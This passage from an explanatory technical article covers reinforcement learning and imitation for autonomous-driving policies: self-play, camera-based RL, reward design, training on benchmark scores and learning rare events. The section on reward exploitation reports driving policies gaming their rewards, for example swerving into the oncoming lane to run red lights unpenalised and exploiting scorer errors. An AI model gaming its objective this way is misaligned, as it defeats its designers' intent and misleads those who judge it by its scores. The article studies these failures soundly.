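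Most driving is uneventful, so the critic usually predicts the result well. The advantage is then close to zero, and the moment contributes almost nothing to the policy gradient. Gigaflow skipped up to 80% of such moments and used its computing time on those that went better or worse than expected.

The policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which is based on Waymo's recordings. It had not trained on the real streets in nuPlan and Waymax, but its training maps were variants of CARLA's. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who were judging their own system, considered only five of these both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision.

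The study reports more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a test where copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, with their weights set to put safety first and with less random disturbance than in training. It compares this with a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but human drivers share the road with other humans and have to notice them before they can react. The result shows that the policy can drive a very long way without incident among careful copies of itself.

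In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. Their reward included 0.25 for each waypoint reached and a collision penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses as much reward in a collision as it gains from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.1 loses less than it gains from one. For drivers with C of at least 0.5, a collision also ended the drive, so they could earn no more reward.

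On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies had driving scores of 17 to 30, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The cars often left the route or got stuck. They also ran stop signs when nobody was coming, because the team's map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the reward had no penalty for passing either. Still, one of the two networks had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow.

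The comparison shows that self-play alone doesn't guarantee lawful driving, even when it teaches a policy to avoid crashes. It doesn't refute Apple's result, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size, had never trained on CARLA's maps, and had far less practice. The network with few collisions had driven for only 57 simulated years.

### Practice from camera images

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, applies reinforcement learning to a policy that has to work from a camera. The team began with a model that combines an image network and a small language model, trained it by imitation on about 3.1 million examples, then let it practise in CARLA.

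During practice, the team froze the pretrained networks and trained a small addition that corrects their plan. It can shift the planned path sideways at four points and change the target speed. Its reward at each step is

r = RC × Πp − P

where RC measures progress along the route, Πp is the product of penalty factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults, and P is a larger penalty for events that end the drive, such as a collision or running a red light.

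The team ran 64 copies of CARLA for about six days and collected 100 million examples. These are the results on the 36 routes of Longest6 v2:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.4 | 0% |
| Plus 10 million examples of practice | 12.7 | 0% |
| Plus 40 million | 25.3 | 14% |
| Plus 100 million | 39.9 | 25% |

The shortest training run made the policy worse than imitation alone. Shi and colleagues also used smaller batches in the shorter runs, so the table doesn't separate the effect of less practice from the effect of smaller batches. They say training failed to converge with batches that small.

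On the short routes of Bench2Drive, the gain was much smaller. CLEAR scored 85.9, compared with 85.1 for an earlier policy that used the same language and image model but was trained by imitation. Wang and colleagues estimate that a different seed can change the score by five points, so the gain may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues claim the best results so far on both benchmarks, but the strongest policy trained only to imitate the LEAD expert had already scored higher on both, although it had more sensors than CLEAR's single camera. Choosing better demonstrations can still improve driving more than a large amount of practice.

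### The cost of a simulator

Gigaflow processed about 1.2 million steps of experience per second. CLEAR averaged about 190 steps per second, even with five times as many GPUs, because CARLA has to render an image for every step and a large model has to process it. CARLA also crashed often, so the team moved it to separate, older machines.

Self-play avoids this computation by giving the policy exact information about its surroundings, but *Pictura* (2026) points out that very few on-board sensors could supply that information. *Pictura* proposes images that show lanes and vehicles as plain shapes and take less computation to render. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains on simplified images, but uses DAgger instead of reinforcement learning because DAgger needs less experience.

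In 2025, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues at NVIDIA called reinforcement learning impractical for end-to-end driving, citing the cost of realistic simulation and the difficulty of designing a reward. That judgement may already be out of date, at least within the company. Gao and colleagues list AlpaGym, which NVIDIA described in 2026, among the systems that use reinforcement learning on camera input in reconstructed scenes. Chitta and colleagues report gaps between published research and industry practice, so these studies are an imperfect guide to how companies train the cars they sell or operate.

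Other road users are hard to simulate, whatever the budget. Recorded traffic moves realistically but doesn't react to the car. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so they react but may not behave like people. A policy could learn, for example, that others always brake when it pulls out, because its copies do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such a policy may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and uses a model of human driving to keep the policy's behavior closer to that of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data to self-play for a similar purpose.

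A policy may also learn the quirks of its simulator. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training varied each car's response to its controls by up to 10% in either direction. Simulators built from recorded drives look more like real streets, but their images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, where a policy most needs practice. *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation* (Álvarez Guinarte, 2026), a master's thesis supervised at the software company Zenseact, reports this problem in one such simulator. Reinforcement learning and closed-loop imitation both gave mixed results there, with some modest improvements.

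Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested how well the gains from RoaD carry over to a simulator that reconstructs scenes by a different method. In 75 scenes, RoaD raised the distance between incidents from 0.28 to 0.75 km in the simulator used for training, and from 0.33 to 0.58 km in the other. The second gain is about half the first, though the uncertainty is large. Real roads differ from both simulators in more ways than the simulators differ from each other.

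## What happens when the optimizer exploits the reward?

An optimizer raises the reward as its designers wrote it, which may differ from what they meant. In the Tartu self-play study, Sisask and colleagues modelled a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing into that lane and run the red light without a penalty.

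Researchers call this reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. In the rest, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it was fully inside the junction. CARLA counts that as a violation, but the training reward did not.

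A policy can also exploit the simulator's physics. In early Tartu experiments, cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, until the team limited the tyres' grip. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that agents can learn to freeze on the road instead of heading for their goal, depending on how the simulator handles collisions.

### The price of a crash

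Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each kilometre it drives and loses P if it crashes. It is behind a tractor on a country road with ten minutes left to drive. If it overtakes, it covers 10 km with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. If it stays behind the tractor, it covers 5 km with a 1 in 10,000 chance. It can also pull over and park, which earns no reward but has no risk of crashing. Any crash happens at the end of the drive, so it does not reduce the distance covered. These numbers are made up.

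The expected rewards are 10 − P/1,000 for overtaking, 5 − P/10,000 for following and 0 for parking:

| P | Overtake | Follow | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −90 | −5 | 0 |

Overtaking has the highest expected reward when P is below about 5,560. Following is best from there up to 50,000, and parking is best above 50,000.

With this reward, driving and parking are worth the same when the car averages P kilometres per crash. Following the tractor leads to one crash per 50,000 km, so it is worth the same as parking at P = 50,000. The US average is about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so P would have to be about 829,000 to make parking worth more than any driving less safe than that average.

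Such a high penalty hinders learning early in training. A policy that still crashes once per kilometre earns more reward by parking as soon as P exceeds 1, and it learns nothing about driving while parked. This tempts designers to set P far too low.

### Checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight checks for a reward function and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate how much a crash would reduce the reward.

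| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a driving style instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | In 7 of 9, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it demand enough safety? | None of 9 demands more than a drunk teenager's |
| Do policies learn to use a loophole? | No blatant cases, one mild one |
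| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count given |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 that described their process |
| Does the paper specify the task fully? | Only 1 of 10 |

Rewarding a driving style can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In a milder case from a racing game, a reward for staying in the centre of the track kept cars from taking the fastest line.

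The drunk-teenager comparison uses the same break-even point as the tractor example, the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and parking equally good. Knox and colleagues compared that rate for each reward with an estimate of how far a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per crash. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the teenager would score higher by driving than by parking. The estimate for the teenager is rough, and Knox and colleagues say the racing game shouldn't have to meet a real-world standard, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much.

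A policy trained with a low crash penalty won't necessarily crash often. If it can avoid a crash without losing much progress, even a small penalty is enough to make it do so. In the Tartu study, drivers with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the penalty's weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. Drivers with a very low penalty for collisions also collided with other vehicles more often. Those with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs of drivers would include one.

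Knox and colleagues reviewed papers from 2017 to 2020, so their counts don't describe current practice. But the same check gives a similar result for at least one reward from 2026. For the most cautious Tartu driver, the reward for eight waypoints offsets the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, driving therefore earns the same reward as staying parked if the car crashes at that speed once every eight waypoints, or roughly every 400 metres.

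Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to use a realistic penalty without teaching the car to stay parked. Training can start from a policy that already drives well, or the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the policy improves. They also propose measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, P for a crash that kills one person is at least 11.6 million.

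### Training on the test score

A team can use a benchmark's score as the reward instead of inventing one. *FactorDrive* (2026) includes the PDM Score, NAVSIM's measure of whether a planned trajectory is safe and useful, in its reward. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al., 2026) also trained its planner on the PDM Score and raised that score from 88.50 to 90.19. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and making more progress, while the collision measure rose only from 98.74 to 98.82.

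The planner may well drive better after this training, but its score is now weaker evidence that it does. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

CLOVER, the planner by Ang and colleagues that picks one of 64 proposed trajectories with a learned scorer, uses the benchmark's evaluator to choose what to imitate. For each recorded scene, the first stage of training works like this:

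1. A program generates 261 candidate trajectories with different speeds, sideways shifts and braking. It can use the map and the recorded future positions of other road users.
2. The NAVSIM evaluator scores up to 180 of them.
3. The program keeps up to 50 that cover a range of results. From these, training picks up to eight that score above 0.8 and differ from one another. Ang and colleagues call them pseudo-experts.
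4. The optimizer trains the planner to propose trajectories close to the human's path and to the pseudo-experts, and trains the scorer to predict the evaluator's results.

Write τᵢ for the planner's proposals, h for the human's path and e for a pseudo-expert. The loss is then

L = minᵢ |τᵢ − h| + 0.5 × meanₑ(minᵢ |τᵢ − e|) + scorer error

The loss uses the minimum error across the proposals, so only the closest proposal has to match each target. One proposal can pass a parked van while another waits behind it, and the loss doesn't penalise the planner for offering both.

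The second stage alternates between training the scorer and the planner 30 times. The scorer trains on the evaluator's results for the planner's current proposals. The planner then learns to propose trajectories like those the scorer rates best, while staying close to its previous proposals. Ang and colleagues are cautious because a planner that only maximised the learned score could exploit the scorer's errors. When they updated the two without alternating, the PDM Score fell below 10. They attribute the drop to the proposals drifting too far, which is consistent with the planner exploiting specific errors in the scorer but doesn't prove it.

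They argue that the scorer needn't be perfect as long as it picks trajectories that are better than average. About 35% of all proposals earned full marks from the evaluator, compared with 70% of those that the scorer rated at 0.95 or higher. This is good evidence that the scorer can raise the PDM Score, but "better" only means that the evaluator rates the trajectories higher.

There is little evidence that CLOVER improves driving. The score rose from 93.7 to 94.1 with the first stage and to 94.5 with both. On NavHard, a harder test that also scores plans from positions the car might reach later, CLOVER scored 48.3, the same as the planner it builds on. It had the lowest displacement error among the methods compared on nuScenes, but a network without cameras can also do well there. None of these tests let the planner drive in traffic that reacted to it. The "closed loop" in CLOVER's full name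 refers to the exchange between planner and scorer.

The newer NAVSIM score includes a comfort measure that compares successive plans. CLOVER scored only 35 out of 100 on it because its chosen trajectory kept changing from one moment to the next. The original PDM Score is calculated for each plan separately, so it doesn't measure this inconsistency. Ang and colleagues raised the comfort result to 75.5 by favouring trajectories close to those of a steadier planner. They tuned the strength of this preference on what they call the "validation/evaluation split", so their result on the newer score may be slightly too high.

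### A higher score with more collisions

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a planner on the score. They adapted a released planner to a new car using 13.2 km of recorded city driving. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on an extended version of the PDM Score. For the closed-loop test, a video model generated the camera's view as the car moved.

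| Training | Open-loop score | Successful drives | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for the executed drive | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a human speed range | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The planner with the highest open-loop score had the most collisions. The score covers a whole plan, but the car follows only about the first half second before planning again. After training with the score as its reward, the planner tended to start each plan about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. Zhu and colleagues found that speeding up the start of a human's recorded path by 1 metre per second changed the path's score by less than 0.001 on average, so the reward barely penalized this error. If nothing else slowed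 the car, seven such plans in a row would add nearly 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

The solution was to score the path the car would follow if it kept replanning. The camera images still came from the recording, but the car's own plans determined its speed and position. This avoided generating new video, which would have made each practice drive take about 19 times as long.

The test used only 90 events of four seconds each, half of them chosen because the released planner had failed on them. The rise in collisions from 7.8% to 12.2% amounts to about four events. But when the team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, collisions fell from 4.4% to 3.1% after training on the score, and the success rate rose slightly.

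Optimizing a learned score can even help without retraining. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) let planners start from their own proposals and search for the trajectory that their scorer rated highest. The researchers report better results across seven planners on NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark. A higher score may therefore come with better or worse driving, and an engineer can't predict which from the score alone.

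### Making a reward harder to exploit

One proposal is to replace the crash penalty with a hard constraint. The PDM Score can give a plan zero for a collision or for leaving the road, but this is not a hard constraint in training, because training raises the average score over many plans. A risky plan that scores 0 if it crashes, with probability q, and 1 otherwise has an average score of 1 − q. A safe and comfortable plan with a progress value of 0.8 scores 11/12, so the risky plan has the higher average whenever q is below 1/12.

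Under a true constraint, the optimizer maximises the reward only among policies that keep the probability of a crash within a set limit. In the tractor example, a limit of 1 in 5,000 would rule out overtaking, however much progress it offered. Enforcing such a limit requires estimating very small crash probabilities, which takes a great many drives in a simulator that produces realistic crashes.

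Engineers can also train a model to learn a reward from human preferences. People compare pairs of drives, and the model learns to give the preferred drive a higher reward. Engineers then don't have to choose the weights by hand, but Knox and colleagues see no way to check the learned reward without already knowing the right one. People's preferences may also reflect driving style more than safety. *DriveDPO* (2025) makes this criticism of TrajHF, a method that adjusts a planner to human driving style, though the paper proposes a competing method. If the people comparing drives rarely see a crash, the model has little data on how bad a crash is.

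Keeping a policy close to human driving limits how far it can deviate to increase its reward. Zhu and colleagues cut the reward by up to half when the car's change of speed at the start of a plan fell well outside the human range. This raised the success rate only from 94.4% to 95.2%. Starting from imitation mattered more. Without it, the same reinforcement learning succeeded in only 84.8% of events, and the car stalled in 14.1%.

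The best-supported safeguard is to judge the policy by a test that played no part in its training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording real measures of task performance separately from the reward, and in the Toyota experiment only the closed-loop test revealed the extra collisions. If engineers keep choosing whichever policy does best on such a test, it stops being independent, and they need another test that they haven't used to make any choices.

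## Why are rare situations so hard to learn?

The loss and the reward are both averages over training data, and nearly all driving is uneventful. For *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of rare scenarios built at Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for events such as an aggressive cut-in, a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. Automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of these, so all kinds of rare event combined made up only 0.03% of the miles searched.

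### One example in 100,000

If a situation makes up 1 in 100,000 training examples and its loss is 100 times the average because the network handles it badly, it contributes 100/100,000, or about 0.1%, of the total loss. Removing that loss completely would lower the loss curve by about 0.1%, and a tiny improvement in ordinary lane keeping would lower it just as much.

With batches of 512, the size Baniodeh and colleagues used, the situation appears on average once in 195 batches. The gradients from the other 194 contain no information about it. They can also undo some of what the network learned from it, because the same parameters control ordinary driving.

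The rare situation's share of the gradient is smaller than its 0.1% share of the loss. With squared error, the loss grows with the square of the error, but the gradient grows only in proportion to the error. A situation with 100 times the average loss therefore has a gradient about ten times the usual size, so its share of the total gradient is closer to 0.01%.

The choice of optimizer makes some difference, at least in theory. If a parameter matters only in the rare situation, its gradient might be zero in 194 of 195 batches. SGD would then move it 195 times more slowly than if every batch produced the same gradient. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which is small for this parameter, so with default settings it would move the parameter only about 15 times more slowly. But if the parameter also affects ordinary driving, ordinary driving mostly determines its typical gradient size,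 and Adam's advantage largely disappears.

Collecting more ordinary driving doesn't change a rare situation's share of the data. Ten times as much data contains ten times as many examples of the situation, but also ten times as many of everything else. The extra examples do help, because no two are quite alike. But if the situation appears once in 100,000 examples, and each example covers ten seconds, collecting one more takes about 278 hours of driving.

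*World Engine* (2026) describes a system for training on rare events. In an experiment in the paper, the policy's score on common scenes rose steadily as the training data grew from about 12,000 to 103,000 scenes, while its gains on rare scenes levelled off.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, turn this arithmetic into a general argument. They divide the training examples into an ordinary set A and a rare, safety-critical set B. Write Y for the gradient from one example, and assume that the ordinary gradients cancel out on average:

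E[Y · 1_A] = 0

Here 1_A is 1 for ordinary examples and 0 for rare ones, and 1_B is the reverse. A batch of n examples then offers two ways to estimate the gradient:

μ̃ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1_B

Both estimates are right on average, but the first also includes the random variation from ordinary examples. Let ρ be the share of rare examples, and assume that gradient size is independent of whether an example is rare. For a single parameter with average gradient μ, the variances, multiplied by n, are E[Y²] − μ² for the first estimate and ρE[Y²] − μ² for the second. The first variance is therefore at least 1/ρ times the second. If one example in a million is rare, the ratio is at least a million.

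Liu and Feng define rarity as −log₁₀ρ, so their statement that the variance grows exponentially with rarity means only that it grows as 1/ρ. Under their own assumption, it is more accurate to say that the signal weakens while the noise stays the same. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), makes this clearer by discussing the signal-to-noise ratio.

In the example above, suppose that ordinary gradients for one parameter average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each rare example has a gradient of 10. Any one of the rare examples, taken alone, would point in the right direction. But the average gradient over all examples is only 0.0001, and the noise in a batch of 512 is about 0.044, more than 400 times as large. Averaging the noise down to 0.0001 would take about 100 million examples, 1,000 of them rare. If the situation were ten times rarer, it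 would take 10 billion.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together in behaviour cloning. Early in training, the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary examples, so their gradients don't cancel. Later those gradients roughly cancel, but by then the rare examples tend to have larger gradients than the rest. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. They also illustrate their argument with a different task, training simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations for testing.

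Their other points don't depend on the theorem. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also gets harder as the driving policy gets safer, because there are fewer close calls to learn from.

One solution is to train only on set B, but this requires deciding what belongs in it. According to the 2022 version, set B should include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show which actions avoid a crash. It should leave out the uneventful minutes before a crash. Training in Gigaflow, Apple's self-play simulator, used a similar idea by skipping moments that went about as well as expected.

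### Recorded, recombined and new

Rare situations fall into three groups, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another:

| Situation | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, but rarely | A cyclist falls in front of the car | Giving the recordings more weight, or practising in scenes built from them |
| Never recorded, but made of familiar parts | A cyclist falls beside roadworks at night | Generated scenes that combine the parts |
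| New | An elephant walks onto the road | Knowledge from other kinds of data, or slowing down and stopping |

Extra weight can't help with a situation that was never recorded. Generated scenes can fill some of these gaps. For example, *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses existing driving logs to create situations that the logs don't contain. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds one to eight hand-designed road users to recorded traffic. It has more than 50 types of scenario, some of which test whether the car honks or obeys a police officer directing traffic.

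A person had to think of each of those scenarios, and nobody can think of them all. Stopped school buses and flooded roads are easy to list in advance, and both have caused real robotaxi failures. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, so they must be relying on what they already know about the world. They suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could give a car some of this knowledge, but warn that such models sometimes produce false information.

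### Repeating the hard examples

The simplest remedy is to show the network rare examples more often. In the case above, repeating each rare example 100 times raises the situation's share of the loss from 0.1% to about 9%. The situation then appears on average once every two batches.

Engineers first have to find the hard examples. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a classifier for this. The team had a planner drive in simulations of recorded scenes, and people found realistic collisions or close calls in 5,600 of the 145,000 drives. The team then trained the classifier on these judgements to score any recording from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to produce such an event.

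*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein et al., 2022) used a model of difficulty to choose training data. A planner trained on an unfiltered sample of driving did poorly in difficult situations because easy ones dominated the sample. Training more often on the difficult ones reduced collisions by 15% and improved route adherence by 14% on an unfiltered test set, so the focus on difficult situations did not make driving worse overall.

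But repeating the same examples adds no new information. If the data contain only five falling cyclists, a large network may memorize the five streets where they fell instead of learning what a fall looks like.

### Objectives that weight the worst cases

Another option is to change the objective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, replaces the average loss over all examples with the average over the worst share q of them:

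CVaR_q(θ) = min over c of { c + (1/q) E[max(ℓ(θ) − c, 0)] }

Here ℓ(θ) is the loss on one example. The best value of c is the threshold that separates the worst share of examples from the rest. Examples with a loss below c contribute nothing to the gradient.

In a hypothetical comparison of two policies, a hazard occurs in 1 of 1,000 examples. Policy A has a loss of 1 in ordinary driving and 100 in the hazard, while policy B has losses of 1.5 and 30. The average loss is about 1.10 for A and 1.53 for B, so minimizing the average loss favors A. Over the worst 1% of examples, the average is 10.9 for A and 4.35 for B, so minimizing CVaR favors B, even though its loss in ordinary driving is 50% higher.

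Group robust optimization divides the examples into groups, such as roadworks, cyclists and cut-ins, and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g. This keeps a small group from disappearing in the average, but only if somebody has defined the group and labelled the data.

In imitation learning, a high loss often doesn't mark the examples that matter, although both methods assume it does. The loss may be high because the human driver turned into a driveway without warning or because the recording contains an error. Braking half a second too late for a pedestrian may add little to the loss, because it may move the planned path by only a few metres. Concentrating on the 1% of examples with the highest loss also leaves only about five useful examples in a batch of 512, which makes the gradient about ten times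 noisier if the gradients of individual examples vary as much as before. *World Engine* guards against bad examples by weighting each example by its quality and keeping the weight between a fixed minimum and maximum.

### Generated scenes

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, often as video. Engineers can use one to simulate situations their cars have rarely or never encountered.

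*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the simulated car's actions, the layout of the road and traffic, or a written description. Example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

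Genie 3 learned from much more than driving, so this approach could generate some situations that are new to the cars. According to Waymo, the images also stay realistic when the car leaves its recorded route, where three-dimensional reconstructions break down. But Waymo gives no measurements of how the model affects driving. In its post, Waymo emphasizes preparing and testing the driving system, while Google DeepMind said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the generated environments are for training vehicles. A generated elephant may also look right but move unrealistically.

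*M4World* (2026) reports a narrower test in which researchers adapted a world model using a few clips of a truck hauling trees, then used the model to generate more clips for training an object detector. The detector found more of these trucks and remained about as good at detecting ordinary objects. This shows that generated clips can make a few recordings more useful for training, but a car that recognizes a strange truck must still decide how to respond to it.

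*VILTA* (2026) argues that scenes produced by rules, resampling or models of existing driving data aren't varied enough. It uses a model trained on images and language to generate difficult scenarios while the policy trains. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi reports fewer collisions after training its policy in a world model, but the result comes from the company's own tests in simulation.

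### World Engine

*World Engine* compares several of these remedies, starting from the same policy each time. The full method has four steps:

1. Train a base policy by imitation, then flag every training scene in which its planned path hits something or leaves the road.
2. Reconstruct the flagged scenes in a three-dimensional simulator similar to AlpaSim.
3. Use a learned traffic model to create variations. Some shift road users' destinations by up to a metre. Others give a nearby vehicle a destination close to the car's own, which can produce an aggressive cut-in.
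4. Let the policy practise in these scenes, and train it by reinforcement learning on a mixture of real and simulated driving.

The last step maximizes

E[R − λ Σ KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

where R is the total reward and the KL term measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the base policy, π_ref. The penalty helps preserve what the policy already does well.

The base policy trained on about half of a set of 103,288 nuPlan scenes. The first step flagged 5,340 of them, or about 10%. "Rare" here describes scenes where the base policy failed, and many of these are far more common than a one-in-a-million hazard.

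For the closed-loop test, the team used 288 failure-prone scenes from separate recordings. Each lasted four seconds, and a drive succeeded if the car neither collided nor left the road. The other columns show PDM Scores and, for progress, one component of that score:

| Further training | Common scenes, open-loop | Rare scenes, open-loop | Rare, successful drives | Rare, progress | Rare, closed-loop score |
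|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Imitation on rare recordings | 87.5 | 52.6 | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on common recordings | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic replays | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
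| Reinforcement learning with interactive practice | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with varied traffic (full method) | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Imitating human drivers in the rare recordings hardly improved the closed-loop results. Reinforcement learning on the same recordings greatly improved the open-loop score but did not increase the number of successful drives. Reinforcement learning on common recordings reduced the success rate. The large gains came only with generated scenes, so neither a reward nor a set of rare recordings was enough alone.

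The synthetic replays raised the success rate by more than 13 points, but progress fell sharply and the score on common scenes dropped by three points. The policy probably avoided some collisions by driving more cautiously. The full method had a slightly higher success rate without these drops. Even so, progress was 47.7 after practice in varied traffic, compared with 56.7 after practice in unvaried traffic, so some of the extra safety may also have come from caution.

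The reward has the same main terms and weights as the PDM Score, so a better score partly reflects training on the test measure. The policy was also trained and tested in the same simulator. These overlaps matter less when comparing the reinforcement learning rows with each other, because they share the same reward.

*World Engine* also claims that its method matches the effect of about ten times as much ordinary training data, or 14 times according to a figure caption. Both numbers are extrapolations, because the full dataset was only about twice as large as the part used to train the base policy.

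The team then applied the method to a driving system from the Chinese company Huawei, with a base policy trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. Further training combined a million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions fell as follows:

| Test scenarios | Kind of collision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | With the vehicle cutting in | 45.5% |
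| 1,206 rare interactions | At intersections | 24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | With pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | With moving objects | 13.2% |
| 10,986 common cases | With stationary objects | 20.0% |

These results suggest that the method can help a much stronger policy, and that training on rare events doesn't have to harm ordinary driving. But without the number of collisions, we can't tell how precise the percentages are. On the road in Shanghai, the new policy drove about 200 km without a safety driver stepping in, while the base policy needed one intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

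The method can't find a type of danger that never appears in the recordings. Repeating the process doesn't necessarily help either. With the smaller nuPlan network, several rounds tended to make the policy unstable, possibly because the network was too small to learn more corrections without losing earlier skills.

### Scores on Waymo's rare scenarios

The dataset of 4,021 recorded segments that Xu and colleagues built at Waymo has become a common test for rare situations. For a critical moment in each test scene, human raters choose three possible paths for the next five seconds and score each from 0 to 10. A planner gets the score of a rated path if its own plan stays close enough to that path. At higher speeds, the plan may be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the path and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five seconds.

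Outside this tolerance, the score is

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where s is the rated path's score and d is the deviation divided by the tolerance, using whichever direction is worse. A plan 20% beyond the tolerance of a path rated 10 gets about 6.3. The planner receives its best result from the three paths, averaged over two moments, but never less than 4.

Training on the dataset of rare examples slightly improved a simple planner that Xu and colleagues built from one of Google's Gemini models, raising its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised the score to 7.30, and generating several plans brought it to 7.39.

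They also credit reinforcement learning, especially with the rater score as the reward. Their evidence is that a planner called Poutine, trained with that reward, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, trained to reduce displacement error, scored 7.56. But the two planners also differed in their training data and written reasoning. HMVLM scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning, and *NativeDrive* (2026) later reached 7.86, also without it.

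Scores have since risen above 8. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.08 for its larger model and 8.06 for its smaller one, which scored only 7.25 on a subset of especially challenging scenes. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.14, the best published result at the time. That paper used a model trained on a different car with different cameras, and adjusted how strongly the model's written reasoning influenced its planned path.

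That is slightly above the 8.10 that Nguyen and colleagues give for a human driver, but it doesn't show that the model handles rare situations better than people do, because the test is open-loop and the minimum score of 4 limits the penalty for a disastrous plan. A planner that gets 4 in one scene out of 20 and 8.35 in the others still averages about 8.13.

### False alarms and unrealistic scenes

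Training heavily on rare dangers can make a car predict them too often. Suppose that once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van, a pedestrian steps out from behind it. A network that recognizes 99% of these cases and wrongly predicts a pedestrian in 1% of the others will brake unnecessarily about 100 times for every time it brakes for a pedestrian. In a training set where half the vans hide a pedestrian, the same network would look 99% accurate.

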